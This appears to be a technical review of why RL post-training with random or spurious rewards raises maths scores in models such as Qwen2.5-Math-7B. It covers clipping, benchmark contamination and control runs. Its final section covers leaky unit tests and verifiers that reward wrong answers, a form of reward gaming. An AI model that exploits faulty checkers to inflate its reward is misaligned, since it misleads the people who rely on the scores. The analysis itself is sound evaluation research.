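Even if updates cancel out on average, a single run can drift a long way. Take a simplified version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that starts with code in 65% of its answers, gets 60.9% of those right and gets 28.0% of the others right. Suppose random updates eventually push it to use code always or never, with no bias towards either. Then 65% of runs would end at 60.9% and 35% would end at 28.0%. The average score would stay at 49.4%, but about two runs in three would gain 11.5 points. The chance of three runs all improving would be 27%, and it would take seven runs to bring the chance of all improving below 5%, so a few successful runs are weak evidence that the updates raise the score on average. This kind of drift can't fully explain the real results, because the real runs rose well past 60.9%.

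The average score can also move. Mao and colleagues show that, for a smooth measure such as the probability of a right answer, the expected change after one small random update is approximately

(η² / 2) × trace(H × C)

where η is the learning rate, H describes how the measure curves as the parameters change, and C describes how the random updates spread in different directions. The result can be positive or negative. For a simple example, suppose an update is equally likely to triple the odds of a right answer or to divide them by three. A model that is right 20% of the time would go to 43% or 8%, which averages 25%. A model that is right 80% of the time would go to 92% or 57%, which averages 75%. Real updates are far smaller, but a training run makes thousands of them.

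### The clipping account

Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping rule gives the random updates a direction. For one token, let R be the ratio of its current probability to its old one, and let A be the rollout's advantage. With the usual limit of 0.2, GRPO tries to increase

min(R × A, clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) replaces any ratio outside that range with the nearest limit. Let μ be the average contribution of the positive advantages, which is the chance of a positive advantage times its average size. The negative advantages contribute −μ, since the total is zero. For a fair coin and 16 rollouts, μ is about 0.48. Clipping removes one side of this balance when the ratio leaves the range:

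| Ratio R | Push from positive advantages | Push from negative advantages | Average push on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +μ | None | Upwards |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | +μ | −μ | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | −μ | Downwards |

On average, clipping pushes a token's probability back towards its old value. Because the limits are proportional to that value, clipping holds back unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. In Shao and colleagues' example, a token with a probability of 0.85 can gain up to 0.15 without being clipped, while one with a probability of 0.02 can gain only 0.004. The limits move with the model after each batch, so likely tokens can keep gaining. This happens in every model, but it raises scores only in those whose common habits are useful, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its habit of writing code.

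The measurements partly support this explanation. The average probability of the tokens in the rollouts rose during random-reward training with clipping, but stayed roughly constant without it. The use of code also rose with clipping.

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways: deleting it from the formula, making one large update per batch instead of eight, or collecting smaller batches, each just large enough for one update. With a single update, the ratio is still 1 when the trainer computes it, so clipping cannot apply. Averaged over several seeds, none of the three versions improved meaningfully, while standard GRPO improved consistently.

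This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. The two versions with a single update per batch were stable, but they also made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less time to drift. The version with clipping removed made the full number of updates and was extremely erratic, and some of its runs reached high scores. Clipping may therefore make a gain more likely or more stable, but scores can rise without it.

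### Algorithms without clipping

Oertell and colleagues approached the same question by changing the algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four methods. PPO and GRPO both use clipping. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) does not, and calculates a rollout's advantage as

advantage = reward − average reward of the other rollouts in the group

The fourth method, REBEL, trains the model on pairs of answers so that the change in their relative probability matches the difference in their rewards.

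RLOO and REBEL raised the score with correct rewards but left it roughly unchanged with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably with random rewards, but GRPO raised it on one seed and lowered it on another. If GRPO consistently reinforced the model's most common behaviours, the score should move in the same direction on most seeds, so these runs are better evidence that GRPO is unstable under random rewards than that it favours good answers.

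A much simpler experiment gives better evidence of a tilt. It used a two-armed bandit, in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options, and gave both options the same expected reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from which RLOO derives, showed no preference, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start. The experiment involved no language, pretraining or test set, so the tilt must come from the algorithm. Oertell and colleagues name clipping and normalisation as possible sources of bias in general. Clipping is the more likely cause with random rewards, because the average advantage is still zero after dividing by the standard deviation.

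The bandit shows the direction of the tilt, but not whether it is strong enough to matter in a language model. The flat RLOO and REBEL curves are also hard to compare with the original experiment. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, by Peter Chen, Xiaopeng Li and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues used different training questions, capped rollouts at 1,024 tokens, halved the batch size and used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷. In Mao and colleagues' formula, the expected change per update scales with the square of the learning rate, so a rate five times lower would make the change 25 times smaller. RLOO might not have stayed flat at the original rate.

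### How often clipping applies

Peter Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward training with settings close to the original ones. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens during training, and the average was about 0.1%. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping cannot cause the gains.

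The calculation alone does not justify this conclusion, because a small correction that keeps the same direction adds up over many updates, while the random, unclipped part largely cancels. After n updates, independent noise grows in proportion to √n and a consistent correction in proportion to n. If the noise is 17 times larger in each update, the correction would equal it after 17², or about 290, updates. The original run of 300 steps made 2,400 updates. The correction may not keep the same direction, but its small size alone does not rule it out.

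Their training runs are more convincing. Several runs without clipping improved, while some with clipping got worse. They also tried tighter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some of these runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended at around 70% whatever the limit. Shao and colleagues had found consistent gains with clipping and no average gain without it, so the two groups disagree about both cases. Single runs vary so much that perhaps neither group did enough of them to settle the disagreement.

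The same experiments weaken another explanation, that random rewards help by making the model more confident. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different continuations, and is low when the model is confident. Entropy fell during training with clipping and rose without it, but the score could improve in both cases. When Peter Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder questions from past AIME exams, clipping still lowered entropy, but accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving.

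### Do stronger models benefit more?

In place of clipping, Peter Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. Suppose n_c of the G rollouts in a group are correct. An accurate verifier would give each of them a reward of 1, which is 1 − n_c/G above the group average. Added up over the correct rollouts, this comes to n_c(G − n_c)/G. Under a fair coin, the same sum is zero on average. They call the difference the damage:

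expected damage = n_c(G − n_c) / G

The table applies this to groups of 16:

| Correct rollouts | Expected damage | Wrong rollouts that get a reward, on average | Correct rollouts that miss one, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 2 | 6 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The formula is symmetric, so the expected damage is the same for a model that gets 4 of 16 rollouts right as for one that gets 12 right. It is close to zero for a model that is almost always wrong. The total damage therefore cannot explain why stronger models would benefit more, so the argument depends on which errors occur. Most errors are correct rollouts that miss a reward when the model is strong, and wrong rollouts that receive one when it is weak. Peter Chen and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that cases with more errors of the second kind account for a shrinking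 share of the damage as the model gets stronger.

To get from there to an improvement, we have to assume that rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than failing to reward a right one. GRPO gives no obvious reason to assume this, because a rollout that misses a reward gets a negative advantage. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, a coin-flip reward will on average reward six correct and two wrong ones and penalise the same number of each, so the effects still cancel. Damage also measures how far random rewards fall short of correct ones, which is little help in predicting whether the model will end up better than it started.

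The experiments fit the proposal better than the mathematics does. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned from R1's solutions, gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. In one run without clipping, the distilled Llama rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Its gradients then exploded around step 150, and its score collapsed. The distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, another strong reasoning model, also improved steadily early in training on the AIME questions that had been too hard for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

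Peter Chen and colleagues take the Llama result as evidence that the gains do not depend on leaked test questions. But they report contamination on MATH-500 in both the base model and the teacher of this Llama model, although their appendix describes the Llama family as uncontaminated. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not improve. This suggests that leaked questions alone are not enough to produce a gain, but it does not show that a gain can happen without them.

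The Llama model's starting score also looks low. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a much smaller model distilled from the same teacher scored 84.9% on MATH-500. The distilled Llama's rollouts were limited to 8,192 tokens, so many answers may have been cut off before they were finished. Training could then have raised the score by making answers shorter.

### Two checkpoints, identical rollouts

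If the number of correct rollouts fully explained the gains, two models trained on the same rollouts and rewards should change in the same way. Mao and colleagues tested this with two OLMo-2-7B checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, which had gained 0.6 and 13.7 points from their own rollouts. They also trained each checkpoint on the other's rollouts, with the same coin-toss rewards and the same initial values for the trained add-on parameters. Each combination of model and rollouts had 16 runs of 500 updates. The tests used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the models could not have memorised the individual answers.

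| Who wrote the rollouts | Who trained on them | Starting score | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

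When both checkpoints were trained on the later checkpoint's rollouts, the later one gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Differences in the rollouts cannot explain this gap, so some property of the model being updated must matter. This shows that the argument about model strength is incomplete, but doesn't refute it, because that argument concerns models that learn from their own fresh answers.

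The best scores are a misleading guide to a typical run. In the row with the 80.0% score, the 16 runs gained about 72 points in total, but 66.5 of those came from the best run. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The gain in the last row is more widespread. Without the best run, its mean is still 11.7 points, so the comparison between 13.7 and 2.9 does not depend on a single lucky run.

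Other experiments by Mao and colleagues provide strong evidence that clipping is not necessary for large gains. In an earlier set of 55 runs with several kinds of reward, the ratio stayed within the clipping range in all 27,500 steps, and large gains still occurred.

### Prompts without a question

The training prompts also matter. Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint from later in mid-training, which scored 20.5% on the arithmetic test, and replaced every training question with random tokens. In one version they kept the surrounding instructions to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. In the other, they made the whole prompt random. They ran each version 32 times.

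The best run with the instruction finished at 68.5%, while no run with only random tokens scored above 23% on any test. Training changed the parameters by a similar amount in both versions, so the low scores weren't due to the model staying unchanged. The instruction therefore made a large gain possible, but the best run alone isn't enough to tell how often such gains occur. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

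There was no problem to solve here, so the gain cannot come from accidentally rewarding correct solutions. More likely, the instruction led the model to write in the style of a worked solution, and some runs strengthened a version of that style that also helped on real problems. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may have learned only to produce answers more reliably. The test allowed only 96 tokens per answer, so learning to reach the answer sooner could have helped a great deal.

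The random-reward runs in this experiment included a small extra term that lowered the probability of every sampled token, regardless of its reward. The term contained no information about right answers, but because of it the average update was not exactly zero.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on either 100 maths questions or 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of general conversations with chatbots. The maths questions improved its maths scores. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, the general prompts produced little improvement on MATH and a decline on the AMC questions. Clay and colleagues attribute the difference to how narrow the prompts were, but the two sets also differ in size and subject. They suggest that probable answers benefit because the model writes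 them more often, so they receive more accidental rewards, but under GRPO they would also receive more accidental penalties.

### Reachability

Mao and colleagues define "reachability" as how far, and how readily, a model can improve from its current state, given a training budget and limits on the training method and the information supplied. Formally, it is the highest expected score that any allowed method can achieve within the budget. Random-reward training uses no information about correctness, so its expected gain is a lower bound on the best expected gain achievable without that information.

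They used this idea to follow OLMo-2-7B through its development. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped, with mean gains of 0.4 and 0.5 points. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random ones only 4.3. Early in mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, four of which scored between 59.0% and 77.5%.

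The last of the three stages that Mao and colleagues describe is unstable. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Their main charts plot the best run at each checkpoint, which makes the stage look more lasting than the means do. The best run also tends to score higher when there are more runs, and random rewards had eight runs per checkpoint while correct rewards had four.

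The term "reachability" names the difference between the checkpoints but does not explain it. Mid-training added GSM8K-style maths problems, along with other changes to the data and the learning rate, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these changes.

*Mirage or Method?* uses pass@k before training to measure how well a model already suits a task, which Wu et al. call "model-task alignment". Their experiments linked many surprising results to this alignment. The claims they tested include that one training example can match a full dataset and that rewards need not be accurate. OLMo at the end of pretraining fits their account, since it improved greatly with correct rewards and little with random ones. But the swings between neighbouring mid-training checkpoints suggest that the starting model's success rate will not reliably predict the result of a particular random-reward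 run.

### A random-reward run as a control

The cause of the gains remains unsettled, but a random-reward run can still serve as the control that Shao and colleagues recommend. Mao and colleagues prove that if independent coin tosses set the rewards and nothing else in training depends on the answer key, replacing the key with any other does not change the distribution of training outcomes. Any gain must then come from the starting model, the prompts and the algorithm.

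The proof no longer applies once someone uses test scores to choose among runs or settings. Choosing the best of eight runs conveys at most three bits of information about the answers, but that can be enough to pick a model that scores 80% over one that scores 14%. Mao and colleagues chose their learning rate after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, only about 11% of which counted as gains. Tuning only the main method or only the control can produce a difference unrelated to the reward.

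One control run is rarely enough to tell whether random rewards can raise the score. At the early mid-training checkpoint, four of the eight random-reward runs produced a very large gain. If half is the true rate, a single control run would miss the effect 50% of the time, three runs would all miss it 12.5% of the time, and five would all miss it about 3% of the time. The control also needs the same prompts, number of updates, clipping limit and additional loss terms as the main experiment, since any of these may change what random rewards do.

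Subtracting the control's gain from the main result does not isolate new ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, but the model trained with correct rewards may have come to answer many of the same questions in a different way, so the 7.7-point difference does not measure what the answer key taught it. A flat control does not establish new ability either. OLMo's 79.5-point gain at the end of pretraining shows that the answer key mattered, but the key may have taught the model new arithmetic or only shown it which of its existing methods to use.

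## Leaked test questions: MATH-500 and freshly generated arithmetic

Leaked test questions are another proposed cause of Qwen's gains from random rewards. MATH-500 is public, and web pretraining data can include its questions and worked solutions. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues looked for signs of this by testing whether models could complete benchmark questions from memory.

### Completing the question

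Researchers gave each model only the first part of a question and recorded how often it wrote the rest word for word. In one example, the prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks how many such n make 2^24 a perfect nth power, and then answered it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the missing 40% of a question. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, before the last two tests existed.

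| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME'24 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME'25 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 saw many MATH-500 questions in pretraining. MinervaMath, which dates from 2022, shows that a test can be old and public without models being able to recite it.

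Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first 60% of the text, compared with 72.2% with the full text. On AIME'24 it got four of the 30 questions right whether it saw 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the text, which is hard to explain without recall. Wu and colleagues contrast the 53.6% with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but that base model answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly, so its low score on the truncated ones is uninformative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison, because it got 43.6% right with the full text. It still got 15.0% right with the first 60%, so some truncated questions can be answered by reasoning or luck.

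The completion test can also miss leakage. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions, while Qwen3-14B, the version with further training, completed 7.4%. The later training probably changed how the model continues a text without erasing what it had learned.

### Arithmetic with no stored answers

To see what the rewards do when a model cannot recall the answers, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic questions, called RandomCalculation. It works as follows:

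1. The program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them.
2. To build an expression with n steps, it takes two shorter expressions whose steps add up to n − 1 and joins them with a random choice of +, −, × or ÷.
3. It repeats this for every length from 1 to 20 steps and produces 1,000 questions at each length.

One five-step question is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

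with the answer 8586.00036544592. More steps make the questions harder. With a chat template, Qwen2.5's accuracy falls steadily as the number of steps grows.

A model rarely gets so many decimals exactly right, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost always be zero. Wu and colleagues instead used a graded reward for an answer a when the correct answer is b:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

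where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For the question above, an answer of 8586 earns more than 0.999, an answer of 8500 earns about 0.495, and an answer of 0 earns nothing. A rising reward therefore means that answers are getting closer, which is not quite the same as more of them being right.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step questions, using 700 of each for training and 300 for testing. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average reward passed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards and wrong labels left the model near its starting level or gave small, unstable gains, which faded as the questions grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with correct rewards, but its average reward never passed its starting model's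 best of 16 attempts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500 come from leakage, not from its mathematical strength. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, because the tests differ in more than leakage. Choosing a good method matters much more in competition maths than in a long calculation whose steps are already laid out. If random rewards mainly strengthen a useful habit such as writing code, as Shao and colleagues propose, they might also help on MATH-500 and do little on the generated arithmetic.

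Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping favours memorised answers because the model already gives them a high probability. They found that before training, the probabilities of number tokens were consistently high in MATH-500 answers and more spread out in ten-step arithmetic. But clipping would favour any high-probability answer, whether the model has memorised it or can easily compute it.

They also compared answers before and after training with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. After training with random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both arithmetic sets. The higher overlap on MATH-500 is consistent with recall, but familiar types of solution could also produce similar wording, and long calculations can diverge after a single different digit.

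### Looking for stored answers inside the network

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026, later at ICML 2026) looks for recall in a model's internal workings. Yan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained on spurious rewards, mainly wrong labels. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and as stable if the model got it right both times.

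Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell as Qwen trained, while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as a sign that the model took a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, which weakened its general language modelling.

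To locate the shortcut, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the starting model, one layer at a time, and checked whether the correct answers returned. The feed-forward blocks, which researchers often regard as the network's store of facts, restored more answers than the attention blocks did. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 of 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The internal states for leaked and stable questions also diverged fastest in layers 18 to 20. They propose that these three layers trigger recall and that later layers turn the signal into an answer.

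They then put the starting model's feed-forward weights back into parts of the trained model. These are the scores on the leaked questions:

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Starting model | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. Accuracy on the stable questions hardly changed.

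The starting model scores 78% in the last row of the table, but its score should be zero if it got all of these questions wrong. The higher score suggests that it could often answer them on another attempt or under different settings, so many of the "leaked" questions may be ordinary cases of elicitation. Resetting the same layers also removed much of the gain on MinervaMath, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of that benchmark's 272 questions in the completion test. Those layers may help with newly correct answers in general, whether or not the model remembers them.

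Yan and colleagues also strengthened and weakened individual neurons during generation. At layer 18, where the effect was largest, strengthening ten neurons raised accuracy on the contaminated tests by 4.4 points and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. Neither change had a consistent effect on LiveMathBench. However, the neurons were chosen partly because their outputs favoured the correct answer's tokens, so strengthening them might help even if the model has not memorised the answers. A sweep across the layers also shows swings of 10 points or more far from layer 18. Scores in the sweep move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a test of only 40 questions.

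A more selective version weakens the neurons only when a classifier at layer 19 flags a question as likely to involve recall. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of them wrong. It flagged none of the AIME'25 or LiveMathBench questions. Yan and colleagues calculate that chance is very unlikely to produce 19 losses and no gains, but all 128 answers were right to begin with, so any disturbance could only lower the score. The missing comparison is to weaken an equal number of random neurons on the same questions. Even if all 19 losses reflect recall, the model still answered the other 109 questions correctly.

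### Gains where recall is unlikely

A model that can recite a question may still solve it by reasoning, and may have been able to do so before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 273 of the 500 MATH-500 questions. Comparing the gain from random rewards on those questions with the gain on the other 227 would test the leakage explanation more directly, especially if the two groups were matched for difficulty. If recall were the main cause, most of the gain should come from the 273 questions.

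In *Mirage or Method?* (August 2025), Wu et al. looked for gains on questions that Qwen could not recite. They chose the Operation questions from KOR-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks meant to depend little on prior knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could not complete the text of any of these questions, even when shown 80% of it, and it was trained on different logic puzzles. Random rewards still raised its score from 27.2% to 53.6%, while wrong labels raised it to 60.8% and correct rewards to 82.4%.

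Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 8.8 points on the same questions with random rewards. On KOR-Bench's logic, cipher and puzzle questions, where both models were weak, random rewards changed Qwen's score by about a point at most. Wu et al. therefore attribute such gains to model-task alignment rather than leakage. Some of Qwen's gain may come from better formatting, since its starting score was less than half of Llama's. That would weaken the case for improved reasoning, but the gain still wouldn't depend on recalled answers.

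Mao and colleagues provide further evidence, because the gains they found from random rewards in OLMo came on newly generated word problems. OLMo also gained from random rewards on questions about invented facts, where it had no answers to remember. The word problems may have been more familiar, since training and test questions could share templates and OLMo had seen similar problems in mid-training. Mao and colleagues distinguish between remembering an answer and knowing a procedure, and count using a familiar procedure on a new problem as generalisation.

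These results show that a random reward can raise a score without recall, but not how much recall contributed to Qwen's 21.4-point gain on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi also consider the cause unsettled, because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Training on the test itself

The usual protection against memorised answers is to train on one set of questions and test on another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked how much difference this makes. They trained one copy of a model with GRPO on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then gave both copies the test. Their measure, the Oracle Performance Gap, is

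gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test

A large gap would mean that seeing the test questions helps. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten test runs, there was almost none:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
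| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |

A tenth of the MATH training questions was enough to reach 73.6%. The gaps were also small for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, for Llama-3-8B and for training with DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 68.8% to 42.0% when it used worked solutions to the training questions, and to 64.2% when it used the test. Because it made the model worse, this fine-tuning is a poor standard for comparison.

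Chen and colleagues take the near-zero gap as a sign that the benchmarks can no longer measure generalisation. But a method that generalises perfectly would also produce no gap, as would one that mainly makes existing skills more reliable, since training on almost any suitable questions could do that. Pretraining may also have already exposed the model to both sets. They reject leakage because the trained models beat the starting model, but training can also raise scores by making recall more reliable.

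A near-zero gap is therefore some evidence that the model did not simply memorise answers during reinforcement learning. The model could still have memorised them during pretraining, which keeping the test questions out of reinforcement learning does not prevent.

An average can also hide a gap on the hardest questions. After training on the hardest of five groups of MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on those problems rose from 52.0% to 64.0%. In a related experiment with unseen problems of the same difficulty, the score rose only from 50.0% to 52.5%, a gain of one question in 40. The checkpoint was chosen differently in the second experiment, so the two gains are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the training problems.

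Chen and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rewrite known questions by replacing a familiar mathematical rule with an invented one. One question required addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. Under that rule, (3x − 2) / (x − 2) equals 3 when x is 0, because the numerator becomes 3 × (0 − 2). The trained model used the normal order and answered 1.

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary questions and 41.2% on the altered ones, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 altered questions and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty questions explain little of the drop. Chen and colleagues think the drop shows the models reciting instead of reasoning, but applying a familiar rule out of habit is different from remembering the answer to a test question. They don't report the starting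 models' scores on the altered questions, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning made this weakness worse, reduced it or left it unchanged.

### Later, generated and altered questions

Each of the main defences against recall has its own weakness:

| Defence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions published after the training data ended | They can be real exam questions of the usual kind | There are few of them, and newer models may have seen them |
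| Generated questions | There is an unlimited supply, with adjustable difficulty | They often cover a narrow skill |
| Altered versions of known questions | They allow a direct comparison with the originals | The change can make a question harder or faulty |

The simplest way to check a claim about exam maths is to test the model on questions published after all of its training data, including the data for reinforcement learning. But these questions can be too hard for the results to show much. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7% of LiveMathBench's complete questions, so a small gain there may reflect their difficulty more than the absence of leaked answers. The smaller gains from spurious rewards on AIME'25 are ambiguous for the same reason.

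Longer generated questions protect better against leakage. A one-step RandomCalculation question that uses only whole numbers from 0 to 100 has about 41,000 possible combinations of numbers and operator, and pretraining data probably contains many of them. A five-step question has more than 10^15, even before counting different arrangements of brackets. Few models will have been trained on a particular five-step question, though they will have been trained on many like it.

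Altered questions are the best way to estimate how much of a gain depends on the original wording or numbers, but only if the tester gives the model both versions before and after training. Suppose training raises the score from 50% to 70% on the originals and from 45% to 55% on versions with new numbers. The gains are 20 and 10 points, so about 10 points are specific to the originals. If the new numbers leave the difficulty unchanged, recall is a likely source of those 10 points. Testing only after training would show a 15-point difference between 70% and 55%, 5 points of which existed before training.

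## Faulty checkers: rewards that rise without skill

A recalled answer is at least correct, but a score can also rise because the verifier accepts more wrong answers. A verifier's false-positive rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Its false-negative rate, b, is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If p is the model's true accuracy, then

reported score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

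Suppose a model solves 40% of problems and the checker rejects 5% of correct answers. Correct answers then contribute 38 points to the score. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, they add 6 points, for a score of 44%. If it accepts 25% of them, they add 15 points, and the score rises nine points to 53% although the model solves no more problems than before.

The false-positive rate can rise even if nobody changes the verifier, because it is an average over the wrong answers that a particular model writes. It goes up when the model writes more of the kind that the verifier accepts. If both error rates stay constant, they shrink the measured gain. The formula can be rewritten as a + p(1 − a − b), so with rates of 10% and 5%, a real improvement of 20 points appears as 17. The score also rises when the false-negative rate, b, falls, for example when a model learns to write its answers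 in a format the verifier can read.

Verifiers differ widely in their error rates. In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score about 45% with the first verifier and 59% with the second. Unit tests tend to accept wrong solutions because a few tests cannot catch every mistake. For 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, auditors found an incorrect patch that passed the tests.

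### One model, two sets of tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how weak unit tests affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and thresholds before collecting the data. The study used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task.

One group of training runs rewarded programs that passed the original, leaky tests, while the other rewarded programs that passed the extra tests, which served as the repaired version. The groups were otherwise the same, each using five seeds to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps. Zhang then tested the models on 292 other problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, always scoring them with extra tests.

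During training, the leaky tests rewarded about 58.8% of rollouts and the repaired tests about 50.4%, a difference of 8.37 points. On the held-out problems, the models trained with the repaired tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the leaky tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of up to 1.5 points would count as minor.

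The 8.37 points are a difference between the two groups, not an increase during training. With the leaky tests, false positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Using those tests to score the model before and after training would therefore probably inflate both scores, but not greatly inflate the gain.

The repaired tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and judged 47.57% of them wrong. The uncertainty is large (36% to 61%) because the errors cluster in a few tasks. Many of the others failed because an extra test was faulty, used an invalid input or hit a time limit. The 2,821 programs were 8.82% of all rollouts in the leaky group. (Zhang once calls this a share of rewarded rollouts, which does not fit the paper's other figures.) Wrong code therefore accounts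 for only about 4.2 points of the extra reward.

The small difference on held-out problems is only weak evidence that the leaky tests did little harm, because training achieved little with either set of tests. It added 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on the HumanEval problems. The data are compatible with a loss of up to 0.75 points from the leaky tests, which would be about a third of the average gain. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests were leaky, the group trained with leaky tests ended 1.60 points behind. But Zhang had not planned this comparison, five tasks account for 60% of the difference, and the difference reversed in another model family.

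### Predicting where the leak would appear

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and defined a task's leakiness as the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. This audit predicted well which tasks would later reward false positives. Across 216 tasks, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives, and controlling for difficulty barely changed it. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

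Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. The false positives are concentrated enough to make repairs practical, since fixing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of them.

The audit misses rare errors. Training later exposed false positives on 74 tasks that had looked clean. The audit typically had 14 passing programs for each of these tasks. If one passing program in 50 is wrong, a sample of 14 will contain no wrong programs about three-quarters of the time.

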